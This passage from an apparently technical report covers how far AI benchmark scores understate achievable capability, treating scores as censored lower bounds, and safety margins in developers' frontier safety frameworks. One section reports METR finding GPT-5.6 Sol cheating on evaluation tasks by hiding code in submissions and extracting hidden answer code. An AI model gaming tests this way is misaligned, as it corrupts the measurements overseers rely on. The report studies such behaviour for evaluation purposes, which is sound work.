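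There is little evidence on how the gains depend on months since release. Gundlach and colleagues say their data cover too little time to show how scaffolds have improved. The most direct evidence comes from *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which audited the public leaderboards for SWE-bench. One team had entered the same scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three different dates, and solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The rise from lowest to highest is a shift of 0.95 in log-odds. In the four other cases where a team had entered the same scaffold and model more than once, the results differed by only 13 to 41 tasks. The large rise may partly reflect a change of weights, because the leaderboard's model labels don't reliably record the version.

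A newer model may call for a lower or a higher prior. Newer models seem to gain less from coding scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on SWE-bench Verified depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. In log-odds, the range fell from 0.83 to 0.24. The effect of prompts has also shrunk. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* found that GPT-5 got exactly the same score with an elaborate prompt as with a plain one. But newer models gained more than older ones from large token budgets on cyber tasks, and the strongest Claude model gained most on the harder GAIA questions. A tester should therefore lower the prior for a new model only if developers have already built the likely improvements into training.

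Sixteen cases are far too few to estimate the separate effects of five variables, several of which tend to vary together. A tester can instead start near 1.6 after a single plain run, or near 0.2 after a well-tuned agent with a large budget, and then adjust for the other variables by judgement.

### Why separate gains don't add up

We can build a prior by adding the typical gains from a better prompt, a better scaffold and a larger budget only if researchers measured each gain on top of the previous ones.

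Adding gains that overlap counts the shared part twice. For example, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% of the smaller set of 300 SWE-bench tasks in the old set-up, 11% with a command line and 18% with SWE-agent. Measured from the old set-up, the command line adds 1.50 in log-odds and SWE-agent adds 2.08. Summing the two would predict a score of about 50% for a system that used both. But SWE-agent already lets the model work interactively, which is most of what the command line provided. SWE-agent's further improvements therefore add only 0.57 to the command line's 1.50, which gives 18%.

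Gains overlap in this way whenever two methods fix the same failures. If the scaffold already makes a model check its work, adding that instruction to the prompt will help less. One method can also increase the gain from another. For example, a larger token budget may be useful only with a scaffold that summarises old messages.

The value of a scaffold also depends on the model. Liu and colleagues tested nine sets of two scaffolds and two models on SWE-bench Verified to see whether the difference between the scaffolds was the same for both models. In six of the nine sets, the difference varied between the models by more than chance could explain. In two of those six, the scaffold that did better with one model did worse with the other. They conclude that no fixed correction for the scaffold can recover a ranking of the models.

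A simple statistical model that adds a number for the scaffold to a number for the AI model still accounted for 98.9% of the variation in their data, but that does little to contradict this. The statistical model used 16 adjustable numbers to fit 20 results, so a close fit was nearly guaranteed.

### Testing the weak premises

The fit treats the sixteen cases as a fair sample of what happens to models after testing. There are three reasons to doubt this.

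**Published gains are unusually large.** Papers rarely report prompts that failed, and a leaderboard usually shows only a team's best attempts. One way to correct for this is to assume that shifts above 1 are more likely to be published than smaller ones by some factor, and to divide the weight of those larger shifts by that factor. Six of the sixteen cases have shifts above 1. If such shifts are twice as likely to be published, the average falls from 0.88 to 0.67. If they are three times as likely, it falls to 0.58, and if five times, to 0.50. The true factor is unknown, but even the largest of these corrections leaves a substantial gap.

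The best remedy would be a complete record of attempts. Researchers at AISI already share their negative results with one another, and publishing them would give other testers a much less biased sample. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes an opposite bias in academic papers, a "publication elicitation gap", in which papers understate what AI can do because of publication delays, limited access to models and poor reporting. Readers should therefore expect a larger gap when starting from an academic paper's score than from a developer's own careful test.

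**People tune their methods on public benchmarks.** This can inflate later scores, and in the worst case the answers leak into the method. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) mentions a report that the official agent for τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, came with solved examples that overlapped the test questions. The largest difference in the paper's own test was 27 points, between GPT-4o's scores with two scaffolds other than that agent. With 15 tasks per scaffold, this is a difference of only four tasks.

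Leaked questions don't seem to explain the large shifts in the fit. Two of the retested pairs, the Olympiad and the public ARC-AGI-3 games, used public problems with none held back as a check, but the average is still 0.82 without them. A more serious worry is that a method can work on unseen puzzles of one kind and be useless for anything else. Halving the shifts for the Olympiad and for the three cases that used scaffolds built for grid puzzles lowers the average to 0.66. One half is an arbitrary choice, but the result shows that the estimate doesn't depend entirely on specialised methods.

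**Ordinary benchmarks may differ from tests of dangerous abilities.** The random-effects model assumes that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that a tester has no reason to expect a higher or lower value in the new case than in the old ones. None of the sixteen cases tests a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The effect of scaffolds differs between benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models rank under different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. The estimate was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, although the second figure is very uncertain. These figures concern rankings, not the size of the gap, but they show that results on one benchmark can be a poor guide to another.

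Evidence from cyber tests is mixed. OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss barely improved its hacking. In the forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues, better elicitation raised the log-odds of success by 0.46 on Cybench, compared with 1.74 on SWE-bench Verified. But AISI estimated that a larger token budget lengthened the best models' cyber time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, the longer horizon corresponds to a gain of about 1.7 in log-odds.

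With evidence on both sides, widening the prior makes more sense than moving it. If the typical shift in a dangerous field differs from the benchmark average by an unknown amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, the predictive interval widens from (−1.0, 2.7) to about (−1.3, 3.0).

### Asking experts instead

People who professionally elicit capabilities from models know about failed experiments and unpublished methods, so a tester could ask them for the distribution directly. The established procedure is the Delphi method, in which experts give their estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note in *Scalable Delphi* that this takes months of coordination and specialists' time, and propose using language models with different expert personas instead. This would be much faster, but the models have learned from the same published papers, so their estimates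 may share the papers' bias towards striking gains.

Lifland and colleagues made a small-scale estimate based on informed judgement in their SaferAI note. They estimated that post-training enhancements add a compute-equivalent gain of about one order of magnitude, or tenfold, per year. The result depends heavily on a constant they guessed, which represents how well different types of enhancement combine. Reasonable values of that constant gave between 0.6 and 1.6 orders of magnitude per year, a factor of 4 to 40. They ask readers not to take the number too seriously.

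The S-shaped curve fitted for HumanEval, the coding benchmark, converts the forecast to the log-odds scale. On that curve, ten times as much training compute raises the log-odds of success by about 1.16. The forecast gain, equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute each year, therefore raises the log-odds by about 1.2 after one year, with a range of 0.7 to 1.9. This is somewhat higher than the fitted average of 0.88, but the two estimates are not independent, because the note's forecast also draws on published successes.

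Their totals are more doubtful than the trend. They sort the five types of enhancement from the largest gain, C₀, to the smallest, C₄, and combine them as

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴),

where M is the constant they guessed. Their final estimates for the five types are 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. With M at 0.6, the total is about 45,000. With M at 0.3 it is about 1,200, and with M at 0.8 it is about 2.4 million. For comparison, they put the limit on what enhancements could add to GPT-2 at competitive programming below 10,000. Their preferred value of M gives a larger total than that for an "average task", so either the combined gains are too high or the average task is very unlike programming.

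Lifland and colleagues expect several biases in their trend to roughly cancel out, but have no data to show it. Developers use more computation on enhancements over time, which makes the methods look better than they are at a fixed amount of computation. Their list also leaves out enhancements they couldn't find or quantify, which biases the trend downwards.

Experts' expectations have also failed in simple cases. Lifland's team expected LATS to make ReAct redundant, and Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. Expert judgement is still needed for questions that can't be settled from the measurements, such as how closely a biology test resembles a coding benchmark. It is less useful for choosing the centre of the distribution, where experts can start from the measurements, even biased ones, and correct them.

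### An illustrative gap distribution

The calculations below use an example normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. These are round numbers that don't come from the fit. The example is for a tester who gave the model suitable tools but tried only one scaffold and a moderate budget, so the evaluation falls between the two halves of the data.

The mean is slightly below the fitted average of 0.88, to allow for publication bias. The standard deviation is clearly smaller than the fitted spread of 0.83 because we assume the tester avoided the worst faults of the weakest first tests. The table shows what the two distributions imply for several first scores.

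| First score | Median later score, illustrative | 95th percentile, illustrative | 95th percentile, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% | 40% | 55% |
| 30% | 49% | 72% | 82% |
| 50% | 69% | 86% | 92% |

The two distributions have almost the same median but differ considerably at the high percentiles. The illustrative distribution gives a 2% chance of a shift above 2, while the fitted one gives about 10%, and three of the sixteen cases had a shift that large. The fitted distribution also gives a 9% chance of a negative gap, which should usually count as zero. A tester who cares most about rare, large gains should repeat any calculation with a standard deviation of at least 0.85, which is close to the full predictive uncertainty of the fit.

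## Treating an evaluation score as a censored lower bound

A tester who has both a measured score and a prior on the gap still has to decide whether to treat the score as an exact measurement or a lower bound. If the score is 30%, an exact reading implies that the model can solve about 30% of such tasks, while a lower bound implies that it can solve at least 30%, and perhaps far more. Statisticians call a value *right-censored* if they know only that the true value is at least as large as the recorded one. The usual example is the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a medical study ends.

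### Exact values and bounds

Statisticians judge a possible value of an unknown quantity by its *likelihood*, which is how probable that value makes the observed data. Let θ be the unknown quantity, Y the thing researchers try to measure and y the number they record. An exact measurement contributes a probability density,

L(θ) = f(y | θ),

and a right-censored one contributes a survival probability,

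L(θ) = P(Y > y | θ).

The density is highest when θ predicts values near y, and it falls on both sides. The survival probability rises towards 1 as θ predicts larger values. A lower bound can therefore be evidence against small values of θ but never against large ones.

James Tobin introduced a model of this kind to economics in *Estimation of Relationships for Limited Dependent Variables* (Econometrica, 1958). He studied spending on durable goods by 735 households, some of which had spent nothing. Amemiya (1982), in *Tobit Models*, explains the zeros by supposing that each household has a desired level of spending, which may be too low to buy even the cheapest product. The data show that level only for households that bought something. Tobin's likelihood therefore multiplies a density for every household that bought something by a probability for every household that didn't. His zeros are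 upper bounds on desired spending, but the same method works for lower bounds, such as a test score as a lower bound on ability.

Truncated data, unlike censored data, leave out the affected cases altogether. A survey that questioned only buyers would be *truncated*, and its analyst would have to divide each density by the probability that a household appears in the survey. Amemiya shows that an ordinary regression gives biased results whether it includes the zeros or drops them.

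### Runs that reach the token limit

Censoring can affect each run of a model on a single task. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times with a limit of 10 million tokens. It succeeds six times, using 24 million tokens in total, and runs out of tokens four times. The tester wants to know how many tokens the model needs on average, and assumes that the number follows an exponential distribution with a mean of m million. A success after t million tokens contributes (1/m) × e^(−t/m) to the likelihood, and a run that reached the limit contributes e^(−10/m). Multiplying all ten terms gives

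L(m) = m⁻⁶ × e^(−64/m),

where 64 is the total number of tokens used, in millions. The likelihood is highest at m = 64/6, or about 10.7. Other ways of handling the four failed runs give lower estimates:

| Treatment of the four runs that ran out | Estimated average need |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 4.0 million tokens |
| Pretend they succeeded at exactly 10 million | 6.4 million |
| Ignore them, but correct for truncation | 8.1 million |
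| Treat them as censored at 10 million | 10.7 million |

The censored estimate depends on the assumption that every run would have succeeded eventually. Under an exponential distribution with a mean of 10.7 million tokens, 99% of runs would succeed within 50 million tokens. If the model misunderstood the task in those four runs, more tokens might never have helped, and this prediction would be badly wrong.

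Testers should therefore record why each run ended. In the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, a run could end because the model reached the token limit or because it kept giving equivalent answers. When the software reported whether answers were right, 39% of the failed runs on TerminalBench had run out of tokens, compared with 14% on FrontierMath, 8% on Humanity's Last Exam and 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. The other failures were not censored by the token limit, although a different prompt might still have stopped the model from repeating itself. Liu and colleagues resumed the same session whenever an agent stopped before it had used its 100 million tokens.

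AISI bases its cyber time horizons on "token-censored success rates". A run with a high token limit shows whether the model would have succeeded under any lower limit, so one set of long runs can supply a success rate for each limit. AISI fits a curve to these rates to estimate horizons at different limits, such as one at 2.5 million tokens and a longer one at 50 million. If a score was still rising when the test stopped, AISI treats it as a lower bound. AISI considers it an open question whether testers can predict performance at high limits from runs with lower limits.

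AISI's fit is also *penalised*, which means extreme parameter values are treated as less plausible. The penalty acts like a prior, so it can affect the result when the data are weak. METR (2026) used a penalised fit for its time horizons until March 2026 and now describes this as a mistake.

The data are weakest when a model solves nearly every task. AISI reports large upper error bars for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because both succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite. In such cases the score is censored because the tasks are too easy, and a larger token budget can't fix that.

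### A worked example with a score of 30%

The whole score can also be a lower bound on what better elicitation could reach. Let A be the model's ability, measured as the log-odds of the best score a stated actor could reach with a stated budget and amount of time. Suppose the first testers' prior for A is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 (a score of 50%) and a standard deviation of 1.5. They then test the model and record 30%, which is −0.85 in log-odds.

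If the score is purely a lower bound, its likelihood is 1 for every ability above −0.85 and 0 for every ability below it. The updated distribution, or posterior, is then the prior with everything below −0.85 cut off and the rest scaled up to total 100%. With φ and Φ as the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, its mean is

1.5 × φ(−0.56) / (1 − Φ(−0.56)) = 1.5 × 0.340/0.714 ≈ 0.71,

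which corresponds to a score of 67%. The 95th percentile is 94%, slightly higher than the 92% the testers would have given before they ran the test.

This method leads to the absurd conclusion that a low score makes a model more likely to be dangerous. Suppose a model would be dangerous if someone could get it to score above 80%, and the prior gives this an 18% chance. After the model scores only 30%, the chance rises to 25%. Under pure censoring, no score can lower the estimated risk, because a score rules out only abilities below it.

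The illustrative gap distribution, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, gives a very different result. If the testers have no prior view of the model's ability (a flat prior), they can add the gap to the score. The median ability is then −0.85 + 0.8 = −0.05, or 49%, and the 95th percentile is 72%. The chance that the ability is above 80% is about 1%.

The table shows how far each method depends on the prior. The means are in log-odds, converted to scores.

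| First score | Prior on ability | Censoring only: mean | Censoring only: 95th percentile | With gap distribution: mean | With gap distribution: 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Standard deviation 1.5 | 67% | 94% | 49% | 71% |
| 30% | Standard deviation 3 | 87% | 99.6% | 49% | 72% |
| 30% | Flat | none | none | 49% | 72% |
| 1% | Standard deviation 1.5 | 50% | 92% | 4% | 9% |

If we treat the score only as a lower bound, doubling the prior's standard deviation raises the mean ability estimate from 67% to 87%, and a flat prior gives no estimate. With this method, a model that scored 1% would still have an estimated ability of 50%. Adding a distribution for the gap between score and ability makes the result nearly independent of the prior for the model that scored 30%.

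Pure censoring treats every size of gap as equally likely, though it looks cautious because it seems to assume nothing about the gap. Before a prior is applied, a model that scores 1% might as easily reach 99% as 2%. None of the evidence on retested models supports that. Censoring alone gives a floor but no ceiling, so a tester who wants a ceiling has to specify how large gaps usually are.

### The stochastic frontier model

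Economists face a similar problem when they study how far firms fall short of the most they could produce with their workers and machines. Their *stochastic frontier model* separates luck, which can push output up or down, from inefficiency, which can only lower it. For a test score in log-odds, the equation is

score = ability + noise − shortfall,

where the noise averages zero and the shortfall is never negative. Treating the score as exact amounts to setting the noise and the shortfall to zero. Pure censoring sets only the noise to zero and allows any shortfall. The frontier model covers the cases in between, and it also allows a lucky score to exceed the model's true ability.

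To apply it to the score of 30%, we can use the illustrative gap distribution, without its negative values, as the shortfall and keep the flat prior on ability. The noise depends on the number of tasks. A score of 30% has a standard error in log-odds of about 0.22 on 100 tasks and about 0.49 on 20 tasks.

| Number of tasks | 95th percentile of ability | Chance that ability is below 30% |
|---|---|---|
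| Unlimited | 72% | 0% |
| 100 | 74% | 3% |
| 20 | 78% | 10% |

So on a small test, the score isn't a strict lower bound even if the testers did everything properly.

A single score can't show whether a model is capable but poorly elicited or weaker but well tested, because the score reflects only ability minus the shortfall from poor elicitation. Economists can estimate typical inefficiency from data on many firms because inefficiency can only lower output, which skews the results. Testers have to estimate the distribution of shortfalls from past cases, so the same doubts apply about how well those cases represent a new model.

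Researchers know more about the noise. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks. Their fullest statistical model gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty. Difficulty depends on how long the task takes people, and also varies randomly between tasks of the same length and between families of similar tasks. They also allow repeated runs of one model on the same task to be correlated.

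That correlation makes repeated runs less informative. If its value is ρ, n runs provide about as much information about a model's average ability on tasks of that kind as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent runs. With ρ at 0.5, five attempts at a task provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones, so a tester who treated them as five independent results would underestimate the noise.

This fit still estimates abilities as METR elicited them, because its equations have no term for how far those fall short of what the models could do. Better statistics can't correct for a poor scaffold if every run used it.

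Nguyen and Fithian also found that difficulty for AI models hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In that range, even a small shortfall in log-odds could make a model's time horizon look several times shorter than it is. Likewise, a large jump in horizon after better elicitation may reflect only a modest gain in ability.

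### METR's horizons as lower bounds

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They called their results "a reasonable lower bound" because they had done limited elicitation, with most of their tuning work going into two models, OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, a later version of the METR paper keeps this view in an appendix.

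They had also used little computation. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of a human expert's pay for the same task, assuming about $144 an hour. A user could therefore spend several times as much per task and still save money. This supports the idea that the horizons understate what an actor with a larger budget could achieve, though it doesn't show by how much.

The horizons may not be lower bounds on ability at real work. Kwa and colleagues gave hired programmers real problems from METR's software, and the programmers took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. At that ratio, a job that takes a newcomer 50 minutes takes a maintainer 3 to 10 minutes, so a model with a 50-minute horizon might replace far less than 50 minutes of an experienced employee's time.

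In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) adds that developers can train models on any task that a program can grade. All of METR's tasks can be graded this way, so they may resemble the models' training more closely than ordinary work does. Models also do worse on messier tasks, such as those where one mistake has serious consequences or conditions keep changing. A time horizon that understates what a model could do on METR's tasks with a better scaffold can therefore still overstate how well it would perform in an office.

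### Scores that overstate ability

A score is a lower bound only if nothing has inflated it, and the simplest cause of inflation is guessing. A model that knows a share k of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4 on average. If it scores 30%, k is about 7%. Correcting for guessing lowers this score by 1.8 in log-odds, more than twice the average gap in the illustrative distribution.

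Luck can raise a score even when guessing is impossible. A model that solves 25% of tasks in the long run has about a 15% chance of scoring 30% or more on a test of 100 tasks. Longer tests reduce this effect, and the noise term in the frontier model accounts for it.

How testers credit answers can also inflate a score. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only a model's first or last submission, instead of crediting any correct one, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the difference on some benchmarks. A score based on the best submission is therefore a fair lower bound only for an actor who can tell which submission succeeded.

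Leaked test questions cause larger errors. If a model has memorised the answers to 10% of the questions and scores 30% overall, it has solved only 22% of the rest. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* used questions whose answers are public, and its author didn't run the planned check on questions with secret answers. McFadyen and colleagues used some public FrontierMath problems and warn that newer models may have trained on some of them. Kwa and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping most of METR's tasks private.

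Overfitting has a similar effect. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 100 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 25% with each. If the results vary independently, the best prompt will score about 33% on average, by luck alone. Kwa and colleagues avoided this for METR's shortest tasks by developing the prompt on a separate set. If a scaffold works on only one benchmark, its score is a valid lower bound only for that benchmark.

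Cheating is the hardest of these problems to correct, because the tester can't observe what the model would have done honestly. METR (2026) found cheating in June 2026 when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, Sol revealed information about the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had run in ReAct.

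| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where the tasks are reliable |

For example, a model might solve a task honestly in 3 of 10 attempts, fail in 2 and cheat in 5. Its success rate is then 30% if the tester counts the cheating attempts as failures, 60% if the tester excludes them, and 80% if the tester counts them as successes.

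Counting cheating as failure gives a lower bound on honest ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on properly. But any cheating METR missed would make even 11.3 hours too high. Counting cheating as success assumes the model could have solved all of those tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out assumes the model would have done as well on them as on similar tasks where it didn't cheat. That seems optimistic, since a model has more reason to cheat when it is stuck. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed.

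METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research work, based partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI progress. That is reasonable, but METR's own test couldn't set an upper limit on Sol's ability, so METR relied mostly on outside evidence for one. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

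How to treat cheating depends on the skill being tested. Breaking into the scoring system gives little evidence about whether a model can write good software, but it may be direct evidence of the skill that a hacking test is meant to measure.

### When effort depends on how able a model looks

The usual likelihood for censored data assumes that the stopping point gives no information about the true value beyond a lower bound. This is reasonable if a study ends on a fixed date, but it fails if doctors withdraw patients who seem close to death, because those patients would have died sooner than others still in the study. Statisticians call this kind of withdrawal *informative censoring*.

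METR's timing of human experts has this problem. In one of its main task collections, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR calculated task lengths from the successes alone. METR notes that treating a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes longer than X hours would increase both the measured task lengths and the models' time horizons. But people often failed for irrelevant reasons, and METR had encouraged them to give up on tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time. When they gave up therefore depended partly on how much work seemed to remain, so the standard censored likelihood would not be quite right either.

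Testers of AI models can make the same kind of choice. If a model looks weak in the first few runs, they may stop and spend their remaining time on a more promising one. The weak model's low score then reflects both its ability and the testers' lack of effort, and how far it understates that ability depends on the score itself.

Suppose model X scores 10% after a single plain run, and model Y scores 30% after careful work with a well-tuned agent. In past cases, the typical gap was about 1.6 after a run like X's and about 0.2 after work like Y's.

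| Model | First score | Expected later score with a gap of 0.8 for both | Expected later score with a gap that depends on effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Y | 30% | 49% | 34% |

Y looks far more capable than X if the estimate assumes the same gap for both models, but the difference almost disappears once the estimate accounts for the testers' effort. The testers' first impression of X would have led to the low score that seemed to confirm it.

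Experienced testers may also stop because the transcripts show that a model lacks some basic skill, and they may be right that more work would add little. In that case, assuming a wide gap for X would be too pessimistic. Testers can't tell from the score alone why work on a model stopped, so they need a record of how much work went into each model and why that work ended.

Testers can avoid much of the problem by setting the minimum effort before they see any results. They can still do extra work on a promising model, as long as they also report its score at the point where they stopped work on the others. The scores at that point come from equal effort, so it is easier to defend using the same gap distribution for all the models.

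## Safety margins and repeat testing

After estimating how far a model's ability might exceed its measured score, a developer still has to decide whether to release the model and with what protections. One approach is to set a danger threshold, a score at which the model would need stronger protections, and require the measured score to stay below it by a *safety margin*. The developer can work out how wide the margin has to be from the distribution of gaps between measured score and ability.

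### From a gap to a margin

Suppose the threshold is 60%, or 0.41 in log-odds, and a model scores 30%, or −0.85. Someone would have to add 1.25 in log-odds to reach the threshold. With the illustrative gap distribution, which has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the chance of this is

P(gap > 1.25) = 1 − Φ((1.25 − 0.8)/0.6) ≈ 23%.

The same calculation run backwards gives the highest score the developer can accept. If it will tolerate a 5% chance of passing the threshold, the margin has to be

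0.8 + 1.645 × 0.6 ≈ 1.79,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% of a normal distribution above it. The first score can then be at most 0.41 − 1.79 = −1.38, or about 20%. The table shows how both results change with the assumed distribution.

| Mean gap | Standard deviation | Chance that a model scoring 30% passes 60% | Highest first score for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
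| 0.8 | 0.3 | 7% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 23% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 30% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 35% | 9% |
| 1.6 | 0.6 | 72% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | under 0.1% | 43% |

If the mean is 0.8, the chance for a model that scores 30% stays below 50% however wide the spread. But the highest acceptable score keeps falling as the spread widens, because a 5% limit depends on rare, large gaps. The sixteen past cases provide the least evidence about these gaps.

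The last row resembles a test with a well-tuned agent and a large budget. Better elicitation lowers the mean gap but also raises the first score, so the lower mean doesn't by itself make a model easier to release. A model that scored 20% in the ordinary test would score about 31% if the testers closed 0.6 of the gap. The benefit comes from the smaller spread, which raises the acceptable score to 43%. Careful testing therefore lets a developer release some models that it would have had to restrict after a cruder test.

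Small tests need wider margins because luck affects the first score more. With 100 tasks, the highest acceptable score in the main example falls from 20% to about 19%. With 20 tasks, it falls to about 14%, so the model could solve at most two of them.

A safety margin in percentage points can't be used at every threshold. The gap between 20% and 60% is 40 points, but a score 40 points below a 30% threshold would be negative. The same gap is 1.79 in log-odds, and a margin in log-odds works anywhere on the scale. With that margin, the highest allowed first score is 4% for a threshold of 20% and 60% for a threshold of 90%.

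The choice of 5% depends on costs, which can't be worked out from the gap distribution. If protections always work, they are worth adding when the chance of passing the threshold, multiplied by the resulting harm, exceeds their cost. At 23%, the harm must be more than about 4.4 times the cost. At 5%, it must be more than 20 times the cost, and the harm from a biological weapon could easily be far greater than that.

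### The margins developers use

Anthropic initially set fixed numbers for safety margins and testing, but later dropped them. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, lists three early rules: a sixfold buffer below the danger level, 1% of compute for elicitation, and a full assessment every three months.

A sixfold buffer in training compute is worth roughly 0.9 in log-odds on the HumanEval coding benchmark, where the fitted curve rises by 1.16 for each tenfold increase in compute. If the threshold were 60%, the buffer would allow a score of up to 38%. Under the illustrative distribution, a model scoring 38% would have a 43% chance of passing the threshold later. One coding benchmark is a weak basis for this conversion, but it suggests that the buffer covered little more than a typical gap.

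Anthropic replaced these rules in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation couldn't yet support a precise buffer. Anthropic (2026) also admits in its update log for the policy that its evaluations in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as step-by-step prompting or best-of-N (making several attempts and keeping the best).

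Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. That is plausible for step-by-step prompting, which added only about 0.2 in log-odds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and similar models in the comparison by Aali and colleagues. It is less clear for best-of-N, because repeated attempts can add much more when an attacker can tell which one worked.

The next versions described the margin in words. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model could keep its existing protections if it was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant available to a moderately resourced group without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. Anthropic also left some margin in case someone stole the model or fine-tuned it through Anthropic's products, though it called these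 effects very difficult to estimate. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold, it would treat the model as having passed it.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version took effect in July. It contains no numerical margin or specific standard for elicitation. Anthropic instead publishes Risk Reports with its evidence about each model's abilities and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

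The consequences of passing a threshold have changed too. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. In the current version, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay development in some situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors. But a safety margin protects people only if crossing it leads to action, and it is now harder for outsiders to predict what Anthropic would do.

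Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with its most capable settings and the best scaffolds available. They also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what people may get from the model in real use.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, says that decisions should include "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't specify their size. As an example, it says OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when the company couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had.

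OpenAI faced this kind of doubt in August 2026 about Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability, the highest level in its framework. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet that threshold as one reason for urgent work on safeguards during training.

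A rule about doubt can be more cautious than a numerical margin, depending on how much doubt is needed to trigger it. In the main example, a model that scores 30% has a 23% chance of passing the threshold, and one that scores 20% has a 5% chance. Neither result rules out danger completely, so the company still has to set a number for how much doubt is too much or rely on someone's judgement.

### What outsiders can check

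The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. OpenAI's governance framework, the public summary of its safety framework, commits the company to update its report on a model if it reasonably believes that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for instance because further post-training has materially changed the model's abilities.

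*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%.

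One argument for building safety margins into thresholds is that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Better scaffolding can also make existing protections inadequate even if the model hasn't changed. In the assessment's part on risk tolerances and thresholds, the median score was 17%, and the best practices combined would have scored only 39%, the lowest such figure for any part.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the highest probability and severity of harm it will accept. The calculation above needs a tolerated chance, such as 5%. A company that hasn't stated one can't derive a margin from any gap distribution, and outsiders can't check whether its margin is wide enough.

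The assessment covers written commitments, so a company with a vague framework may still test its models carefully. It also predates Anthropic's rewrite. But Stelling and colleagues criticise phrases such as "as appropriate" for leaving companies free to decide later, and OpenAI's promise of "appropriate" margins has the same weakness.

### METR's six-month forecast

In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used a safety margin based on time. It assessed whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within about six months, either by speeding up AI research more than tenfold or by surviving and acquiring resources without human help. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

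METR made its forecast in three steps:

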